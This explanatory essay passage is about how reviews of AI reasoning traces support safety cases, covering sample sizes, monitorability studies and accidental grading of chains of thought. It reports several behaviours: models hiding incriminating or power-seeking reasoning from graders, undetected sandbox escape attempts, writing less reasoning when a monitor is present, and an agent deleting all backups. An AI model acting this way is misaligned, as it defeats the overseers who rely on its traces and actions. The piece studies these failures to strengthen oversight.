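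Reported numbers can also be wrong, and no checklist will reveal an error that every reviewer missed. An outside expert could reread a random sample of the traces that the developer's reviewers passed. If 10% of those traces were invalid and the expert would recognise the errors, 30 rereadings would have a 96% chance of uncovering at least one invalid trace. If 1% were invalid, the chance would be only 26%. This check can catch a careless review, but confirming a very low invalid rate would take about as much reading as the original review.

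## From a reviewed sample to a safety claim

A safety claim is about what a system will do in use, but even a large, blinded and fully reported review supports only a statement about traces, such as "fewer than 1% are invalid". A safety case is the argument that connects the two, and a trace review is one piece of evidence in it.

### Where trace review enters a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a clearly structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular context. The context matters because a model may be safe enough to teach algebra but not to run a power station. The paper also criticises how AI alignment researchers have used safety cases. An earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they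 consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, structured safety documents should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

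The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, writes that OpenAI's guidelines cover training that makes misaligned behaviour less likely, containment of the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and real-time monitoring. Trace review matters most for monitoring. The guidelines call for monitors with high recall (sensitivity), so the developer needs a detection study. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the safety case, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and sets out both in a dissent report. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. A dissenter could test a trace review by asking who chose the traces, what the reviewers could see, and how many known errors they caught.

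### The premises

An argument from a trace review to a safety claim has at least four premises:

1. The traces people read represent the traces the model produces in use.
2. The reviewers detect invalid traces at a known rate.
3. The traces reflect what drives the model's behaviour.
4. The model and its use stay as they were during the review.

Random sampling from real use is the best support for the first premise. Careful reading can't replace it, because a trace contains no information about what the sample left out. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, new kinds of failure appeared that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A developer also has to say which use the claim covers, because a sample from one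 setting may not represent others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for research, staff use and public release.

Human review can support the second premise directly, through a detection study with enough invalid traces and reviewers, but it can't support the third. The readers tested by Levy and colleagues did little better than chance at telling which sentence in a trace had caused another, and more readers or traces would not have fixed that. Evidence for the third premise has to come from experiments on the model. The fourth is a prediction, so a review can support it only if people repeat the review later and get a similar result.

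Even if all four premises are true, valid reasoning can lead to harm. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs, and the agent correctly works out that deleting every backup would save the most money. Reviewers who check only validity will pass the trace, because each step is valid. A low invalid rate is therefore useful in a safety case where the danger comes from mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose. If the danger is a model that deliberately works against its developers, reviewers have to look for signs of that, and someone has to measure their sensitivity to those signs separately.

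Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make about such a model: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. The claim that the model never attempted subversion is much stronger than any claim about a rate. If reviewers who make no mistakes read 299 random traces and find no attempt, they can conclude only that attempts occur in fewer than 1% of traces, with 95% confidence.

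Suppose instead that an automated judge reads every trace, catches each subversion attempt with 90% probability and finds none. If there had been two attempts, the judge would have missed both only 1% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that there was at most one. But it would have missed a single attempt 10% of the time, so even this much larger review can't show with 95% confidence that there were none. The calculation also assumes that the judge doesn't have a kind of subversion it always misses.

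### From a claim to hours of reading

Suppose a developer wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of a model's traces are invalid. Two people read each trace, and together they catch 70% of the invalid ones. Some traces come from related questions, which gives a design effect of 1.5. The developer will make the claim only if someone investigates every flagged trace and finds none invalid.

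| Step | Claim of under 1% | Claim of under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Traces to read if reviewers missed nothing | 299 | 2,995 |
| Traces if pairs catch 70% | 427 | 4,279 |
| Traces with a design effect of 1.5 | 641 | 6,419 |
| Readings, at two per trace | 1,282 | 12,838 |
| Hours, at 15 minutes per reading | about 320 | about 3,210 |

The first claim takes one person about eight 40-hour weeks, and the second nearly two years. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and no study appears to have measured how long it takes to judge whether an ordinary trace is valid. In the closest measurement, Pandit and colleagues' mathematicians needed two and a half hours per solution. If that time covers both readings of a trace, the two claims would take about 1,600 and 16,000 hours. Traces of short, routine tasks should take much less time than olympiad proofs, and the records of long-running agents may take much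 more. A developer can measure the actual time by timing reviewers on the first 50 traces.

The plan leaves out some of the work. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of valid traces, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will flag about 60 of the 641, and someone has to examine each one closely. The 70% also has to come from a detection study. If pairs of reviewers caught 80 of 100 known invalid traces in that study, allowing for the uncertainty in that result raises the number of clean traces needed from 427 to about 520. With the same design effect, that means reviewing 780 traces, which takes 390 hours. The detection study, with 100 invalid and 100 valid traces, adds 100 hours, not counting the time experts spend establishing which traces are invalid.

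If one reviewer working alone catches 60% of invalid traces, supporting the same 1% claim takes 747 readings, or about 187 hours instead of 320 with pairs. A plan that allows five confirmed invalid traces gives good models a better chance of passing, but with pairs of reviewers it needs about 2,250 traces and 1,125 hours.

### A low rate at a large scale

Suppose the developer completes the longer review and shows that fewer than 0.1% of traces are invalid. If the model produces a million traces a day, there could still be almost 1,000 invalid ones a day. The true number may be far lower, but the review can't establish that. Whether 1,000 a day is acceptable depends on the task, because slips in homework help are a nuisance but faulty dose calculations could kill people.

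Human reading alone can't bring the bound down to a handful of invalid traces a day. To show that fewer than one trace in a million is invalid, with the same reviewers and design effect, people would have to read about 6.4 million traces twice. At 15 minutes per reading, that is 3.2 million hours, or more than 1,800 years of full-time work for one person.

An automated judge could read all million traces every day, but people would still have to check the ones it flags. If 1,000 traces are invalid, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it will flag 900 invalid traces and about 10,000 valid ones. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 340 people working eight hours a day, and the judge would still miss 100 invalid traces. For high-volume uses, a safety case therefore has to include safeguards that limit the damage from an invalid trace, such as a pharmacist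 who checks each dose.

### How developers measure monitorability

Developers usually measure monitorability, which is less demanding than proving that traces reflect what drives behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluation suite, uses GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and multiplies its sensitivity by its specificity. In the suite's intervention-style evaluations, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect from the trace that the change affected the result.

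Model answers vary from run to run, so a hint can seem to have an effect when the difference is only due to chance. When Guan and colleagues released most of the suite's datasets in April 2026, they added a cross-fit filter to address this. Cross-fitting means choosing cases using one part of the data and scoring them on another, so that the same chance results don't affect both which cases are included and how well the monitor scores.

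A developer can't use the suite's combined score directly in a plan like the one above. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity scores 0.63, and so does one with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If two reviewers had these rates for detecting invalid traces, and someone rechecked every flag, a 1% bound would take 332 clean traces with the first reviewer and 427 with the second. A report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately. Replacing either the model or the monitor also requires a new measurement.

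OpenAI tests separately whether a model can control what it writes in its trace, since a model that can do so could hide its reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) combined problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words, to create more than 13,000 tasks. Across 13 models, the share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often remarked in the trace that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail. Following such instructions is only a stand-in for hiding a plan, and a model might be better or worse at hiding when it has its own reason to do so.

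### The accidentally graded traces

In 2026 OpenAI found that graders had seen reasoning traces during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had a policy against this and discovered the problem with a new automated check. Graders (here, language models that read and score transcripts) help set the reward during reinforcement learning. If a grader sees the trace and gives higher scores to innocent-looking thoughts, the model may learn to leave out incriminating ones while behaving just as badly. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear fall in monitorability but says OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

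Anthropic had a similar accident on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward calculation and affected three models before anyone noticed.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research called this moderately strong evidence because it ruled out a large effect. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news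 would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for those measurements to detect. Two graders that never see the trace but have slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so an effect that changes 1% of scores could be lost in the noise. The review also describes a scenario in which a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected training attempts, and the grader marks it down only in those. The model gradually learns to keep quiet about the goals, and its monitorability score doesn't change because the rest of its reasoning stays the same. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so such penalties would occur in 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times the product of its own two figures.)

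By the sample-size methods from earlier sections, perfect reviewers would need to read about 3,000 affected traces from early in training to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mention of such goals. Showing that the mentions later disappeared would take more reading, because one mention before the change and none after it could easily be chance. Reviewers would need to read about 6,700 traces from before the change and 6,700 from after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A review that checked only validity would miss the change at any sample size, because a trace that leaves out a goal can still consist of correct steps.

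OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces, and nearly all of them put pressure on more samples than the accidental grading had. Certain properties of the traces, such as how confident they sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but pointed out that rare mentions of bad intentions might respond to training at a different speed. It estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such mentions. Even if it had, Redwood thought the traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, and the main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

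How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much readers trust the developer. Redwood Research judged OpenAI's post very reasonable if readers assume that the missing details are favourable, and not at all convincing if they assume that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade them. OpenAI did not disclose the total amount of training, an important detail that is commercially sensitive. A certificate meant for outsiders should persuade a sceptical reader, so a developer that can't publish such details could let an independent auditor see them. Outside review also led OpenAI to add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

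### Monitorability is weakening

In March, OpenAI thought models' control over their traces was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing anything down, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace, although OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning on mathematics cut this control more than tenfold in one small open model. The March result evidently doesn't hold for all training.

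The link with text prediction is awkward for developers, because better prediction is a central aim of initial training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assessed how oversight was likely to change, based partly on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

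According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was tested on mathematics problems without written working and solved ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. The premise that traces reflect what drives behaviour is most plausible for problems that a model can't solve without writing, so this result weakens it.

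The institute also tested monitors that see a model's actions but not its trace. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Including the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, about 16% ended in an undetected escape. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The newest model tested, which the institute did not identify, had a success rate of 32%, so the rate doesn't rise with every new model. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

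Models also react to being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Traces from a test may therefore differ from traces in everyday use, even on identical tasks. A developer can reduce this problem by sampling from real use and ensuring that nothing in the prompt reveals which traces people will read.

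Some of the decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's own output, without using a monitor that the model could learn to fool. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose traces had become less monitorable in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

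### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate that traces are valid should apply to one version of a model, one range of tasks and one set of operating conditions. It should lapse when any of these changes in a way that could affect the result. New training is the clearest case, but a new tool, a different system prompt or a sudden influx of users from another field could also change how often traces are invalid. OpenAI's guidelines contain a similar rule. 卜 reports that the company must have a plan to immediately pause all affected training runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

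Large reviews may take too long to be useful. Four reviewers who each read for 30 hours a week would finish the 320-hour review in under three weeks, but the 3,210-hour review would take them almost 27. OpenAI announced in March that it would start reporting trace control with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September. A team that began the longer review in March would have finished at about the time of the September release, and GPT-5.5 had come out in between. To finish the longer review in four weeks, the developer would need 27 reviewers and would first have to check that each of them detects errors well enough.

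Between full reviews, a developer can read a small random sample each week to catch sudden changes. Suppose a model is certified to have an invalid rate below 0.1%, and pairs of reviewers who catch 70% of invalid traces read 100 new ones every week, each from a different question. The reading takes 50 hours a week. At an invalid rate of 0.1%, the reviewers would find an invalid trace in about 7% of weeks. If the rate rose to 1%, they would find one in about half of all weeks, and at 5% in 97%. Weekly reading would therefore catch a large rise quickly, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could go unnoticed for months. It would also miss new kinds of error that the reviewers don't recognise, so the detection study needs fresh examples from each new version.

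Frequent renewal also makes it more likely that some version will pass by chance. If a developer reviews 12 versions in a year and each one is exactly at the limit, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes.

### Where the medical comparison fails

A model may write a different trace if its input shows signs of an evaluation, and its developer may train it, deliberately or by accident, to produce traces that pass review. A tumour, by contrast, doesn't look different because a radiologist is about to examine it. The targets of medical tests do sometimes change. Some malaria parasites have lost the gene for the protein that common rapid tests detect, so infections with them can go undiagnosed. But that change spread through natural selection over many generations, whereas a developer can change how a model writes in a single training run.

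Medical tests also stay in use long enough for several teams to study the same test in different hospitals and for researchers to combine the results in a meta-analysis. An AI model may be out of date before a second team has finished reviewing its traces. Developers also can't assume that next year's traces will mostly resemble this year's, as doctors can with cases of a disease.

A trace is also less direct evidence than a scan. An X-ray of a broken bone is a physical consequence of the break, while a trace is text that the model produces, more like a patient's account of how much they drink. Doctors find such accounts useful, but when the patient has a reason to mislead, they don't rely on them alone and can order a blood test. Similarly, a trace can be checked against an experiment on the model's internal activity or a record of its actions.

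Methods from medicine are slow and static relative to AI development. This limits what a certificate can cover, but it doesn't make informal reading an adequate substitute. If one reviewer of unknown sensitivity reads 50 traces chosen for convenience and finds nothing wrong, the result is weak evidence even about the current version of the model, and replacing that version next month doesn't make the evidence stronger.

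Adaptation makes some precautions more important than they are in medicine. Training a model on its reviewers' verdicts may remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss, so a developer should keep the traces and verdicts used for certification out of training. Reviewers should also face new test cases in each detection study. Because models are replaced quickly, the developer has a reason to prepare the parts of a review it can reuse with later models, including the definition of an invalid trace, the software that hides scores and names, and a pool of trained reviewers. It then has to collect new traces and measure detection again for each version, but it doesn't have to redesign the whole review.
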